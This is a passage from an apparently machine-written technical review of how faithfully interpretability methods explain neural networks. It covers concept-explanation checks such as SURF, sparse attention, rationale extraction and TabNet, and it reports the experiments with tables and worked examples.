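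Their alternative, called SURF, deletes nothing. It applies to methods that explain a finished network by finding concepts in its internal vectors and giving each concept an importance for each class. SURF tries to rebuild the network's output from the explanation alone:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k}$$

Here $p_{i,k}$ is the strength of concept k for class i in the current image, $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the rebuilt class score. Kumar and Ahuja keep the formula this simple because it represents the calculation a reader would have to do mentally. A more powerful formula could hide the faults of a poor explanation.

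They then compare the rebuilt scores with the network's own by taking the average absolute difference between the class scores. They also convert both sets of scores to probabilities with softmax and take half the sum of the absolute differences, which gives 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for no overlap. If the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the explanation gives them 0.6 and 0.4, this probability error is 0.3.

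To test the measure itself, Kumar and Ahuja used an explanation that they knew to be perfect, made from the weights of the network's final layer. They then randomised the importances, and finally the concepts as well. A sound measure should report more error at each step. The probability errors for SURF and for the tests that came with two earlier methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP, were:

| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
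| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's test | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's test | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ICE's test does not use the importances, so it cannot detect that they are wrong. ConceptSHAP's test trains a small network to rebuild the internal vector, and the random explanation scored far higher than the perfect one.

Kumar and Ahuja went on to compare seven methods on a network that sorts photographs into 101 classes, with five concepts per class:

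| Method | Probability error | Same top class as the network (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3 |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2 |

They conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. One reason they give is that most of the methods learn the concepts for a class only from images of that class, and so rebuild its score badly for other images. The sparse autoencoder's lead was not stable across networks, since its error rose to 0.567 on VGG11, an older design. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as explanations included more concepts.

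Whether an explanation is faithful enough depends partly on its purpose. ICE picked the network's top class 98.9% of the time, which may be enough for someone who only wants to know why the network chose that class. Probability error also penalises differences of scale, because halving every class score keeps the ranking but makes the probabilities much more even. However, scale cannot fully account for the error, since even the sparse autoencoder's rebuilt class scores had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with the network's own.

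SURF covers only the final layer, where the network's own calculation is linear. Kumar and Ahuja exclude concept bottleneck models, arguing that a model that is its own explanation needs no such check. In a bottleneck with a linear final layer, the complete list of scores and weights reproduces the output exactly, so SURF could measure only what a shortened list leaves out. An error of zero would support the claim about the final layer, but it would not rule out leakage in the concept scores.

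## Does sparse attention show which inputs drove a prediction?

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace reported that ordinary attention weights correlated only weakly with gradient and leave-one-out importance scores, and that very different weights could give the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that these scores are not a ground truth, so a weak correlation doesn't rule out attention as an explanation. Neither paper considered sparse attention, which seems to identify the relevant inputs more clearly because it gives most words a weight of exactly zero.

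### What the weights apply to

Attention usually assigns weights to an encoder's hidden states, as in the translation network of Bahdanau and colleagues. Each hidden state corresponds to the position of one word but can also contain information about other words.

Take the three-word review "not really funny". Suppose the encoder builds the second hidden state half from the vector for "not" and half from the vector for "funny":

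$$h_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_3$$

Sparsemax gives this state all the weight, so the explanation consists of the word "really". Suppose also that the final layer turns the vector for "not" into −3 and the vector for "funny" into 1, and that a negative output means an unfavourable review. The output is ½(−3) + ½(1) = −1. Setting each word's vector to zero in turn, with the attention weights held fixed, gives:

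| Deleted word | Weight at its position | Output | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | – | −1.0 | – |
| not | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| really | 1 | −1.0 | 0 |
| funny | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The first and third hidden states add nothing to the weighted sum, so the claim about the layer is true, but the claim about the input is false because the selected word is the only one that has no effect on the output.

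More generally, if hidden state i takes a share $m_{ij}$ of its content from word j, and attention gives that state a weight $a_i$, then word j has an effective weight of

$$e_j = \sum_i a_i\, m_{ij}$$

Sparse attention makes most of the $a_i$ zero. The effective weights are sparse only if the selected states also draw on few words. If a single selected state draws on 20 words, all 20 can affect the output. (Real encoders are not linear, so the shares change with the input, and gradients can only estimate them locally.)

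Stacking layers makes this worse. Suppose each position in a transformer keeps its own vector and adds information from two others in every layer. After six layers, a vector can depend on up to 3⁶ = 729 positions, even though attention in every layer is sparse.

Sparse attention might even encourage the encoder to mix information from different words. If a prediction depends on "not" and "funny" together, a softmax network can give weight to both positions, but a network that puts all its weight on one position has to combine the two words earlier, in the encoder. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) suggest that this happens in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*.

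They also repeated two experiments from the 2019 dispute, which show that encoders can rearrange information in this way. When they forced a trained network to use very different attention weights and kept its other parameters fixed, its accuracy on film reviews fell from 90% to 76%. When they instead trained a new network to use weights equally far from the original, accuracy stayed at 90%. The new encoder had probably moved the useful information to the positions that now got the weight.

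### Can a reader recover the prediction?

Treviso and Martins judged explanations by whether a "layperson" could use them to guess a classifier's prediction. An explainer passed some of the input's words to the layperson, which guessed the prediction from those words. The communication success rate (CSR) is the share of inputs for which the guess matches the classifier's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. The layperson was usually a simple linear model that ignored word order, because a more powerful model might guess well even from a bad explanation.

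They used five datasets: film reviews from SST and IMDB, business reviews from Yelp, news articles from AgNews, and the SNLI sentence pairs. For SNLI, the explainer chose words from the premise and the layperson also saw the whole hypothesis. The classifiers were recurrent networks with softmax, 1.5-entmax (α-entmax with α = 1.5) or sparsemax attention, and their accuracies differed by less than one point on every dataset. The success rates (%) were:

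| Classifier and message | SST | IMDB | AgNews | Yelp | SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax, random words | 69.41 | 67.30 | 92.38 | 58.27 | 75.83 |
| Softmax, largest gradients | 79.35 | 86.30 | 96.49 | 70.54 | 76.74 |
| Softmax, largest weights | 84.18 | 93.06 | 97.59 | 81.00 | 78.66 |
| 1.5-entmax, all selected words | 83.96 | 92.55 | 97.30 | 81.38 | 77.25 |
| Sparsemax, all selected words | 85.23 | 93.24 | 95.92 | 83.55 | 82.04 |

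Messages about the softmax classifier had a fixed length for each dataset, between four and ten words. Sparsemax selected an average of 2.6 words on SST, 12.9 on IMDB, 4.1 on AgNews, 23.9 on Yelp and 8.3 on SNLI. Messages were longer with 1.5-entmax, with the highest average, 60.6 words, on Yelp.

Treviso and Martins warn that success rates are comparable only between explanations of the same classifier, because some classifiers may be easier to predict. The table therefore doesn't establish that sparsemax is better. For the softmax classifier, the words with the largest attention weights had higher success rates than both random words and the words with the largest gradients on all five datasets.

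A fair test of the zeros compares two messages from the same sparse classifier, one with all the selected words and one with a fixed number of the highest-weighted words. With sparsemax, the success rates differed by at most 0.1 points on three datasets, while sending all the selected words was about one point better on Yelp and one point worse on SNLI. With 1.5-entmax, sending all the selected words was worse on four of the five datasets. Sparsemax therefore removes the need to choose how many words to send, but it doesn't find a better list than a fixed-length cut-off.

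Treviso and Martins also replaced the machine layperson with people, who saw the words in shuffled order for 200 inputs each from IMDB and SNLI. On IMDB, people guessed the softmax classifier's prediction 89.25% of the time from its top five words, and the sparsemax classifier's 87.75% of the time from the words it selected, which averaged 12.8 per input. On SNLI, the figures were 72.00% and 72.25%. People did worse when shown the words with the largest gradients, guessing correctly 73.50% of the time on IMDB and 65.75% on SNLI.

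### Communication without faithfulness

Treviso and Martins describe their communication success rate (CSR) as a criterion for plausibility. They also argue that sparse attention is more faithful by construction, but CSR doesn't test that claim.

An explainer that knows the prediction could send "excellent" for every positive prediction and "awful" for every negative one. The layperson would always guess correctly and learn nothing about the classifier's reasons. To reduce this risk when training an explainer and a layperson together, Treviso and Martins barred the explainer from sending very common words and, by the end of training, let it see the prediction only 20% of the time.

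On IMDB, this explainer reached a success rate of 98.50% with the machine layperson and 96.75% with people, using fewer than three words on average. On SNLI it reached 93.50% with the machine but only 58.00% with people. The gap on SNLI suggests that the explainer and the machine layperson had partly learned a code that people don't understand.

Attention is less open to this trick because the network computes the weights before it makes its prediction. But a layperson can match the classifier's prediction just because some words reveal the correct label and the classifier is usually right. The sparsemax classifier was right on 91.5% of the IMDB reviews, and its layperson guessed the correct label for 89.7%. They agreed 93% of the time, compared with the roughly 83% expected if their mistakes had been independent, so they tended to make the same mistakes. The selected words may have carried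 information specific to the classifier, or the same difficult reviews may have misled both.

The experiment rules out complete mixing. If the words had no connection with the hidden states at their positions, the words with the largest weights would have been no more useful than random ones. On IMDB, the words with the largest weights raised the softmax classifier's success rate from 67% to 93%.

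### Does attention match the importance of the inputs?

Meister and colleagues tested the input claim more directly. They used three binary classification tasks: the sentiment of IMDB reviews, the sentiment of SST sentences, and the topic of 20News newsgroup posts. For each task they trained a BiLSTM (a recurrent network that reads in both directions) and a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer. They compared softmax with sparsemax, and varied the sparsity with sparsegen, in which a larger λ gives weight to fewer items.

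They began by measuring how many words influence each hidden state. From gradients they computed each word's share of the influence, and then the entropy of these shares, scaled so that 0 means that one word has all the influence and 1 means that all words have the same influence. The averages were:

| Model | IMDB | 20News | SST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiLSTM, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
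| BiLSTM, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

In a 200-word review, an entropy of 0.71 is equivalent to 43 words sharing the influence equally, so a hidden state in these models is a poor stand-in for any single word. But the table does not support the idea that sparse attention increases mixing, because entropy was slightly lower with sparsemax in five of the six comparisons.

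Meister and colleagues then compared the attention weights with gradient importance, once for the words and once for the hidden states. They used Kendall's τ-b, the rank correlation with a correction for ties:

| Model | Words: IMDB | Words: 20News | Words: SST | States: IMDB | States: 20News | States: SST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiLSTM, softmax | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
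| BiLSTM, sparsemax | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

Sparse attention in the BiLSTM identifies the influential hidden states almost perfectly, but it correlates far less with the influential words, as in the "not really funny" example.

The evidence that sparsity weakens the correlation between attention and word importance is mixed. Replacing softmax with sparsemax lowered attention's correlation with gradient importance in four of six cases, and with leave-one-out importance in three of six. Meister and colleagues emphasise a steady decline in the correlation as λ rises, but this comes from a plot for IMDB alone. They call the decline surprising and infer that sparse weights may, if anything, be less faithful.

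Ties limit how high a rank correlation can be, which may explain part of the fall. If attention selects 13 words from a 200-word review, τ-b cannot exceed 0.36, even if those are the 13 most important words and are ranked correctly. Treviso and Martins found that sparsemax selected about 13 words on average on IMDB. If the BiLSTM of Meister and colleagues selected a similar number, its correlation of 0.31 was near the maximum.

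The limit doesn't apply to hidden states. A state with zero weight also has a zero gradient, so the ties occur in both rankings. Part of the contrast between 0.98 and 0.31 therefore comes from how the correlation is calculated, and raising λ would lower the correlation with the words even if attention always selected the right ones. Meister and colleagues do not report how many words their models selected, so the size of this effect is unknown.

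### A contradiction about entropy

Meister and colleagues also asked whether sparser attention makes the whole prediction depend on fewer words. They measured the entropy of the words' influence on the output and correlated it with λ. For the BiLSTM, the correlations were −0.94 on IMDB, −0.68 on 20News and −0.87 on SST. For the transformer, they were −0.83, −0.41 and −0.81, respectively.

In their preprint, Meister and colleagues interpret these negative correlations as showing that entropy rises with sparsity. But they define λ so that a larger value means sparser attention, so a negative correlation means that entropy falls. The conference abstract doesn't mention this trend, so it doesn't settle whether the table or the text is wrong.

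If the table is right, sparser attention was correlated with influence concentrated on fewer words, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion. Even so, this would be only weak evidence for sparse attention. A correlation shows the direction of a trend but not its size, and the entropy stayed high in all the models, so none of them depended on just a few words.

### How both papers can be right

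Treviso and Martins ask whether a reader can infer the prediction from the selected words, while Meister and colleagues ask whether the prediction is most sensitive to those words. The answers can differ for the same network. Suppose a review contains 12 negative words, and the hidden state at "dull" gathers information from all of them. If attention selects that state, a reader can guess from the word "dull" that the prediction was negative. But the prediction depends on all 12 words and hardly changes when "dull" is deleted.

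Treviso and Martins' own results show the same divergence. On IMDB, the words with the largest gradients gave a success rate of 86%, compared with 93% for the words with the largest attention weights. The two methods evidently chose different words, and the words the prediction was locally most sensitive to made worse messages. We can't tell from this which list was more faithful.

A better test would run the same classifier on only the selected words and compare the result with that from the same number of randomly chosen words. CSR uses a different model in place of the classifier, and a rank correlation doesn't measure the combined effect of the selected words. Meister and colleagues recommend following up their work with the deletion measures of DeYoung and colleagues.

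### When the relevant part is known

Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, avoided having to measure importance by building a task in which they knew which part of the input mattered. Each input was a set of nine small photographs. One showed a car, a plane or a bird, and the model had to name which. The other eight showed things such as frogs and ships, which had no bearing on the label. The training data did not identify the relevant photograph.

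Their model scored each photograph separately, turned the scores into weights, and classified the weighted average. Pandey and colleagues counted how often the relevant photograph got the highest score. They tried averaging the raw pixels and averaging the features from the sixth layer of the scoring network. No information passed between photographs before attention in either version, so the selected vector always came from a single photograph. The results, averaged over three runs, were:

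| What the model averaged | Function | Accuracy (%) | Correct focus (%) | Photographs with weight above 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixels | Softmax | 95.04 | 79.77 | 4.2 |
| Pixels | Sparsemax | 95.80 | 91.43 | 1.9 |
| Sixth-layer features | Softmax | 95.12 | 86.21 | 4.7 |
| Sixth-layer features | Sparsemax | 94.23 | 85.54 | 2.5 |

Sparsemax improved the focus by almost 12 points when the model averaged pixels, but made no real difference when the model averaged features, as most practical attention models do. On a second, synthetic dataset of points in a plane, it changed the focus by less than one point in both versions.

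Sparsity alone does not seem to explain the improvement. A penalty that pushed softmax towards sparser weights left the focus unchanged for pixels and lowered it by 2.6 points for features. Spherical softmax, which squares each score and divides by the sum of the squares, had the best focus for features (91.34%), although it spread its weight over as many photographs as softmax did.

Pandey and colleagues also found that a model can focus on the wrong item and still classify every input correctly. In one of their synthetic examples, a three-class model with perfect accuracy gave the relevant item the highest score only about 67% of the time. With photographs, such a model might score cars and planes above the background pictures but birds below them. When the input contains a bird, attention then selects a background picture, such as a frog. A car or a plane would have been selected if present,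 so the classifier learns to answer "bird" whenever it receives a background picture.

In this case the input claim fails even without mixing. The answer would stay the same if the frog were swapped for a ship, but would change if the unselected bird were swapped for a car. Exact zeros don't prevent this, because the model can give the frog all the weight and still be right. An unselected item can affect the prediction because its score helps determine which item gets the weight.

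### Sparse attention in transformers

An early test on a larger transformer gave conflicting results. In *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019) replaced softmax with sparsemax in a model that summarises news articles. In the encoder, 97% of the attention weights could be zero without affecting the quality of the summaries. When they used sparsemax in all but the top layer of the decoder, the individual heads looked more specialised, and a new pattern of attention to determiners (such as "the") or pronouns appeared.

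Removing any single head from the softmax model made no significant difference, except for one head that had been trained to copy words. In the sparse model, nine heads made a difference. But when Baan and colleagues trained each model to switch off as many heads as possible, the sparse model worked without 43 of its 64 heads, and the softmax model without 34. One of the remaining encoder heads attended almost exclusively to the word "the". So a head with a readable pattern was not necessarily one the model needed. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites similar findings for ordinary attention, where some heads with high weights were dispensable, and concludes that only interventions can establish what a head contributes.

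Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, went much further with two trained language models, GPT-2 and the seven-billion-parameter OLMo. They did not use a sparse normalisation function. They kept softmax and gave each connection between two tokens a gate, which is open with a probability that depends on the query and the key:

$$A_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad \text{weight}_{ij} = A_{ij} \cdot \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

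Here σ is the sigmoid function, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for an open gate and 0 for a closed one. Further training minimises the expected number of open gates, on condition that the model's prediction error stays below a limit close to its original value. The penalty on open gates automatically grows while the error is below the limit and shrinks when the error exceeds it.

After this training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its possible connections and OLMo used 0.44%, with almost no loss in prediction quality. For GPT-2, that is far less than one connection per token in each head. Sparsemax could not produce this pattern because it always selects at least one item.

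This approach could address the problem of mixing. In a transformer, information passes between positions only through attention, so if nearly all the connections in every layer are closed, a researcher can trace the remaining ones back to the input. Draye and colleagues show this for a tiny model that adds two-digit numbers. The sparse version attends first to the two digits it has to add, then to the carried digit if there is one.

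The language-model experiments measured the smallest set of attention heads that accounts for 90% of the model's preference for a correct answer over a wrong one. On a task that involved copying a sequence of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed nine heads, while the original needed 61. Across all the tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

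One of their examples shows that a selected token can carry information from other tokens. Given "The opposite of 'large' is", the sparse model answered "small", mainly through five connections from the last token back to "large". But the keys at "large" depended on features related to both "opposite" and "large", because the vector at that position already contained information about the earlier word. Listing only "large" would therefore leave out part of the reason for the answer.

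The gates also provide a weaker guarantee at the layer itself than sparsemax, where deleting a token with zero weight leaves the layer's output unchanged. The gates act after softmax, so a token behind a closed gate still counts in the sum that softmax divides by. If three tokens have softmax weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first gate is open, deleting the third token would raise the first one's weight from 0.5 to 0.625 and change the output.

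The explanations also describe the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists the need for fine-tuning as the main limitation of this kind of method. Draye and colleagues measure how small the circuits are, not whether the selected input tokens account for the output. They also advise against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

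In *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP*, Zohra, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put α-entmax into the last attention layer of the image model CLIP without retraining it, then used CLIP to label every part of a photograph. On one standard dataset, the overlap with the correct regions rose from 13% to 23%. The gain was largest where softmax had spread its weight beyond the object. In a variant whose attention was already concentrated, the change lowered the overlap from 45% to 43% because it removed useful weight. These results measure how accurately the model finds the right region rather than the faithfulness of its attention.

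Arthanari, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Token Routing in Efficient Transformers*, did delete parts of the input, though their model selects tokens with a separate gate, not sparse attention. Only the selected tokens go through the model's compute-intensive layers, while every token goes through a set that needs less compute. To test a gate's ranking, they masked the 20% of tokens it ranked highest, then the 20% it ranked lowest, and measured how far the model's confidence in its original prediction fell.

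With a gate that learned its ranking entirely from the training task, masking the top tokens lowered confidence by 0.123 on a set of yes/no questions, and masking the bottom tokens lowered it by only 0.010. With a gate that started from a list of function words such as "the" and "of", the falls were 0.115 and 0.122, so its ranking was no guide to what mattered. The two models were almost equally accurate. (Both of these versions reweighted the tokens without dropping any, but the learned ranking also passed the test when the model kept only the top tokens.)

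A version that selected tokens at random lost only 2.6 points of accuracy but failed the masking test, so restricting a model to a few tokens does not by itself make the selection informative. A ranking based on ordinary attention passed, so passing did not require exact zeros. The learned gate failed on the same questions when Arthanari and colleagues built the model from RoBERTa instead of BERT, and they could not find out why.

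No one appears to have directly repeated Meister and colleagues' experiment on a current language model. Draye and colleagues' sparse models would be good candidates for such a test. Researchers could trace the open connections back from an answer to the input tokens, delete all the other tokens, and check whether the model still gives the same answer.

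## Is selecting directly from the raw input more faithful?

Attention selects from hidden states that already mix information from many words. One remedy is to select from the raw input, before its parts are combined. A selector network processes the input and selects which words, table columns or graph edges to keep, and a predictor network receives only those. In work on text, the kept words are called a rationale and the approach rationale extraction.

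Write m(x) for the selector's mask, with a 1 for each item it keeps and a 0 for each item it drops. The prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \text{pred}\big(m(x) \odot x\big)$$

where ⊙ multiplies item by item, so every dropped word becomes a blank. Two inputs that leave the same masked text always get the same prediction. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, call this property "certification of exclusion", meaning that unselected input cannot contribute to the prediction.

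Selecting directly from the raw input is more faithful for the predictor, but not for the selector and predictor together. If the mask stays fixed, replacing an unselected word cannot change the output. But the selector's input includes that word, so replacing it may change the mask and therefore the text the predictor receives.

### How a selection can contain the answer

Suppose that every film review in a dataset contains both "the" and "a", that half the reviews are positive, and that the selector may keep only one word. The selector could learn to keep "the" when the review is positive and "a" when it is negative. The predictor would then only have to learn which word goes with which label.

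Given "the plot was a dull mess", the selector keeps "a" and the predictor answers "negative". If "brilliant puzzle" replaces "dull mess", the selector keeps "the" and the predictor answers "positive". The predictor never receives the words that led to its answer, and the explanation is a word unrelated to the film.

Half of the reviews that contain "the" are positive, but all of the reviews where the selector kept "the" are positive. The information about sentiment therefore comes from the selector's choice rather than from the word itself. A sufficiency test would miss this problem, because the model gives the same answer when its whole input is "a".

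In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) consider a selector and predictor trained together, with a penalty for each selected feature. They prove that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution keeps at most one feature per input.

Jethani and colleagues demonstrated the failure with L2X, a method from *Learning to Explain* (2018). L2X looks for the features with the highest mutual information with the output, those that most reduce uncertainty about it, and the user sets how many to select. They applied it to 784-pixel images of handwritten digits and had it select one pixel from each. It classified 96.0% of the images correctly, compared with 97.8% for a model that received every pixel. Choosing one of 784 positions can convey up to 9.6 bits of information, and identifying one of ten digits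 takes only 3.3, so the pixel's position alone can encode the digit.

Their detection method, EVAL-X, trains a separate evaluator on inputs with a random half of the features masked. A random mask contains no information about the label, so the evaluator can learn only from the features' values. In the toy case, the evaluator would give "the" a 50% chance of being positive. Retraining a model on the selected features, as Hooker and colleagues do, would not reveal the code, because the new model could learn it too.

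Jethani and colleagues also built a selection method, REAL-X, whose predictor learns from random masks in the same way. BASE-X is a control version in which the selector and predictor learn together, and INVASE is an earlier method that also trains them together. The results on the digits were:

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor (%) | Accuracy under EVAL-X (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
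| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

The evaluator did little better than guessing when given L2X's pixels. Its accuracy of 11.4% may be somewhat too low, since it trained on images with about 392 visible pixels and rarely saw images with only one. The test also favours REAL-X, whose predictor trained in the same way as the evaluator. But the gap between BASE-X and REAL-X is large, and the two differ mainly in whether the predictor could adapt to the selector.

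REAL-X prevents arbitrary codes, but its selections can still be one-sided. If a review contains both "brilliant" and "dull", the selector can use the rest of the text to classify the review as negative and keep only "dull". The predictor then responds to the ordinary meaning of "dull", but the explanation doesn't show why the selector left out "brilliant".

### How training produces a code

Liu and colleagues think that the selector and predictor can develop a code by accident. If the selector happens to keep full stops slightly more often in positive reviews, the predictor learns to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review, and training then rewards the selector for strengthening the pattern. In an example that they admit is cherry-picked, a standard model kept only a full stop from a beer review and correctly predicted "positive".

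In a test of this idea, a selector was trained to keep about 10% of each review, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy, but one trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments seemed to contain little about the reviewers' opinions.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect. The first predictor did much worse on validation reviews than on training reviews, so it had memorised some of its training data, and the second predictor had not been trained on anything like the fragments. Still, a predictor can reach high training accuracy without a meaningful selection.

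The remedy adds an attacker, a network that picks words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats full stops as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can pick one from a negative review. Further training pushes the predictor towards giving each label equal probability when it receives the attacker's words.

In all nine combinations of three sets of beer ratings and three selection lengths, the remedy raised the F1 score of the model's selections against passages that people had highlighted, by up to nine points. F1 combines the share of selected words that people highlighted with the share of highlighted words that the model selected. The increase is evidence of plausibility, but the attacker's success rate bears more directly on codes. That rate fell from a much higher level to around 50%. However, an attacker can also succeed without exploiting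 a code, by quoting the one complaint in a favourable review.

### Table columns and TabNet

Jethani and colleagues describe a second way for a selector to leave out inputs that matter. In one of their synthetic datasets, the label depends on columns 1 and 2 when column 11 is negative, and on columns 3 to 6 otherwise. A selector can use column 11 to choose the right group, then drop column 11 itself. The predictor can infer which rule applies from which columns it receives.

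L2X, INVASE and BASE-X selected column 11 in only 24%, 41% and 35% of cases, respectively. REAL-X always selected it, but 10.7% of the columns it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE and BASE-X. Explanations for patients with chest pain could also leave out an important input. A blood test for troponin, a marker of heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest x-ray is more informative, but the explanation could show the scan without the blood test.

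Arık and Pfister (2019), in *TabNet*, use sparsemax to select columns over several steps. At each step, the network does the following:

1. It computes a score for each column from the output of the previous step.
2. It multiplies each score by a factor that depends on how much earlier steps used the column, to limit reuse.
3. Sparsemax turns the results into weights.
4. The network multiplies the columns by these weights and processes them. Part of the output contributes to the prediction, and the rest goes to the next step.

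Arık and Pfister tested TabNet on six synthetic datasets, each with 10,000 training rows. One of them, Syn4, uses the same rule about column 11. In another, Syn2, the relevant columns are the same for every row. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Model | Syn2 | Syn4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No selection | 0.789 | 0.558 |
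| L2X | 0.823 | 0.678 |
| INVASE | 0.877 | 0.787 |
| Only the relevant columns, chosen in advance | 0.873 | 0.774 |
| TabNet | 0.892 | 0.776 |

Selection clearly helped, and TabNet did about as well as a model given only the relevant columns. Its masks for Syn4 gave weight to column 11 and almost none to irrelevant columns. However, the published masks don't show what the models in the table selected. They come from separate models, trained on 10 million rows because that produced sharper masks.

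Arık and Pfister write that a column with zero weight should make no contribution to the decision. Its value does not enter the processing in step 4, but TabNet computes its first mask from the whole row, so the column can still affect which other columns get weight. The weights themselves may also carry information. If a column's value is always 1, multiplying it by a weight of 0.3 or 0.7 gives the weight itself, which later layers can use. The synthetic tests check whether relevant columns get weight, but not whether the weights themselves convey the answer.

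TabNet also combines its masks into one importance score per column, giving more weight to steps with larger positive outputs. The score leaves out the final linear layer, which could multiply those outputs by zero, so a step could look important without affecting the prediction. Recent users still mostly accept TabNet's explanations without checking them. *One scale to rule them all* (2026), which uses TabNet to predict whether cells survive irradiation, says that the model provides "intrinsic interpretability".

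### Random gates and SPECTRA

Many rationale extractors use random gates, which give each word a probability and then draw a 1 or a 0 at random to keep or drop it. Gradients cannot pass through a random draw, so designers estimate the gradient from samples or replace the draw with a smooth approximation during training. The sampled estimates vary a lot, and the models can end up selecting everything or nothing. Sparsemax avoids the random draws but offers no direct control over the number of words selected.

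Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, use a deterministic method with a budget B. For word scores s, it chooses weights z by solving

$$\max_z\ s \cdot z - \tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|^2 \quad \text{with } 0 \leq z_i \leq 1 \text{ and } \sum_i z_i \leq B$$

A bonus for keeping neighbouring words favours selecting whole phrases. Without this bonus, the method would reduce to sparsemax if the weights had to add up to exactly 1. With a larger budget and no bonus, each weight is still the word's score minus a threshold, but limited to between 0 and 1.

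For the scores 2.0, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.3 from earlier sections and a budget of 2, the threshold is 0.85 and the weights are 1, 0.65, 0.35 and 0. Three words get nonzero weight because this formula limits the total weight, not the number of words.

Guerreiro and Martins trained each method with five random seeds, and the table gives the average scores, with the lowest and highest in brackets. The first F1 score is for classifying hotel reviews, and the other two are for overlap with human highlights. The first two methods kept a fixed number of top-scoring words at test time. HardKuma is a variant whose gates can also take values between 0 and 1.

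| Method | Classification, hotels | Overlap, beer | Overlap, hotels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random gates, sampled gradient | 0.66 (0.62–0.69) | 0.19 (0.13–0.30) | 0.16 (0.12–0.30) |
| Random gates, smooth approximation | 0.83 (0.73–0.92) | 0.27 (0.14–0.39) | 0.36 (0.27–0.48) |
| HardKuma | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) | 0.37 (0.00–0.90) | 0.52 (0.37–0.57) |
| Sparsemax | 0.89 (0.87–0.92) | 0.48 (0.41–0.55) | 0.17 (0.07–0.31) |
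| SPECTRA | 0.91 (0.90–0.92) | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) | 0.37 (0.34–0.40) |

SPECTRA was the most consistent. HardKuma was about as accurate, but its overlap with human highlights on the beer reviews ranged from 0 to 0.90, and some runs selected no words at all. Sparsemax's low overlap on the hotel reviews is partly due to length. It kept about 3% of the words, while SPECTRA's budget was 15% and people had highlighted whole sentences.

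None of this tests faithfulness. SPECTRA's selector and predictor still learn together, so removing the randomness doesn't stop them from developing a code.

Guerreiro and Martins also tried the method on SNLI and similar data, where it matched words between the two sentences of each pair. In one version, the predictor had the full encodings of both sentences as well as the matches. In a stricter version, it got information about the first sentence only through the matches. With a limit of four matches on SNLI, the stricter version scored 0.82, compared with 0.85 for the first version. With a limit of six on the more varied MNLI dataset, it scored 0.68, compared with 0.75.

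Another of their experiments shows how little a selection can reveal about a prediction. They tested a matching model on sentence pairs in which the second sentence shares many words with the first but does not follow from it, and the model got 0.5% of them right. After they added 30,000 similar examples to its training data, it got 99.98% right, yet the matched words looked much the same. The extra training had changed how the predictor used the matches, which the explanation does not show.

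### Sparsity and faithfulness in graphs

*Augment to Interpret* (Scafarto, Ciortan and colleagues, 2023) studied the relationship between sparsity and faithfulness in graphs. Its model, INGENIOUS, gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1, then computes a vector representing the weighted graph. The model doesn't fully avoid mixing, because it scores edges using node vectors, and each node's vector already contains information about the node's neighbours. It also keeps fractional weights after training rather than setting them to exactly zero.

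The faithfulness test deletes the graph's edges from highest to lowest weight and records how far the graph's vector moves, averaged over the whole process. It then repeats this from lowest to highest. The faithfulness gap is the first result minus the second, so a large gap means that high-weight edges affect the vector much more than the rest. On one synthetic dataset, INGENIOUS scored 0.86 and 0.26, a gap of 0.60.

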